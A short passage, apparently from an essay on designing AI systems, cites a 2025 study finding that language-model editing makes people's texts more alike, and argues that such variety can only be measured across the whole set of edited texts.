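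Some things that belong on a list can't change in any single run. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that when language models polish people's writing, they preserve the core content but make the texts more alike, with 21–50% less variance in their complexity. Checking each text separately would not reveal this loss, because variety is a property of a set of texts. To protect variety, a designer would have to think of putting it on the list and then measure it across everything the system edits.
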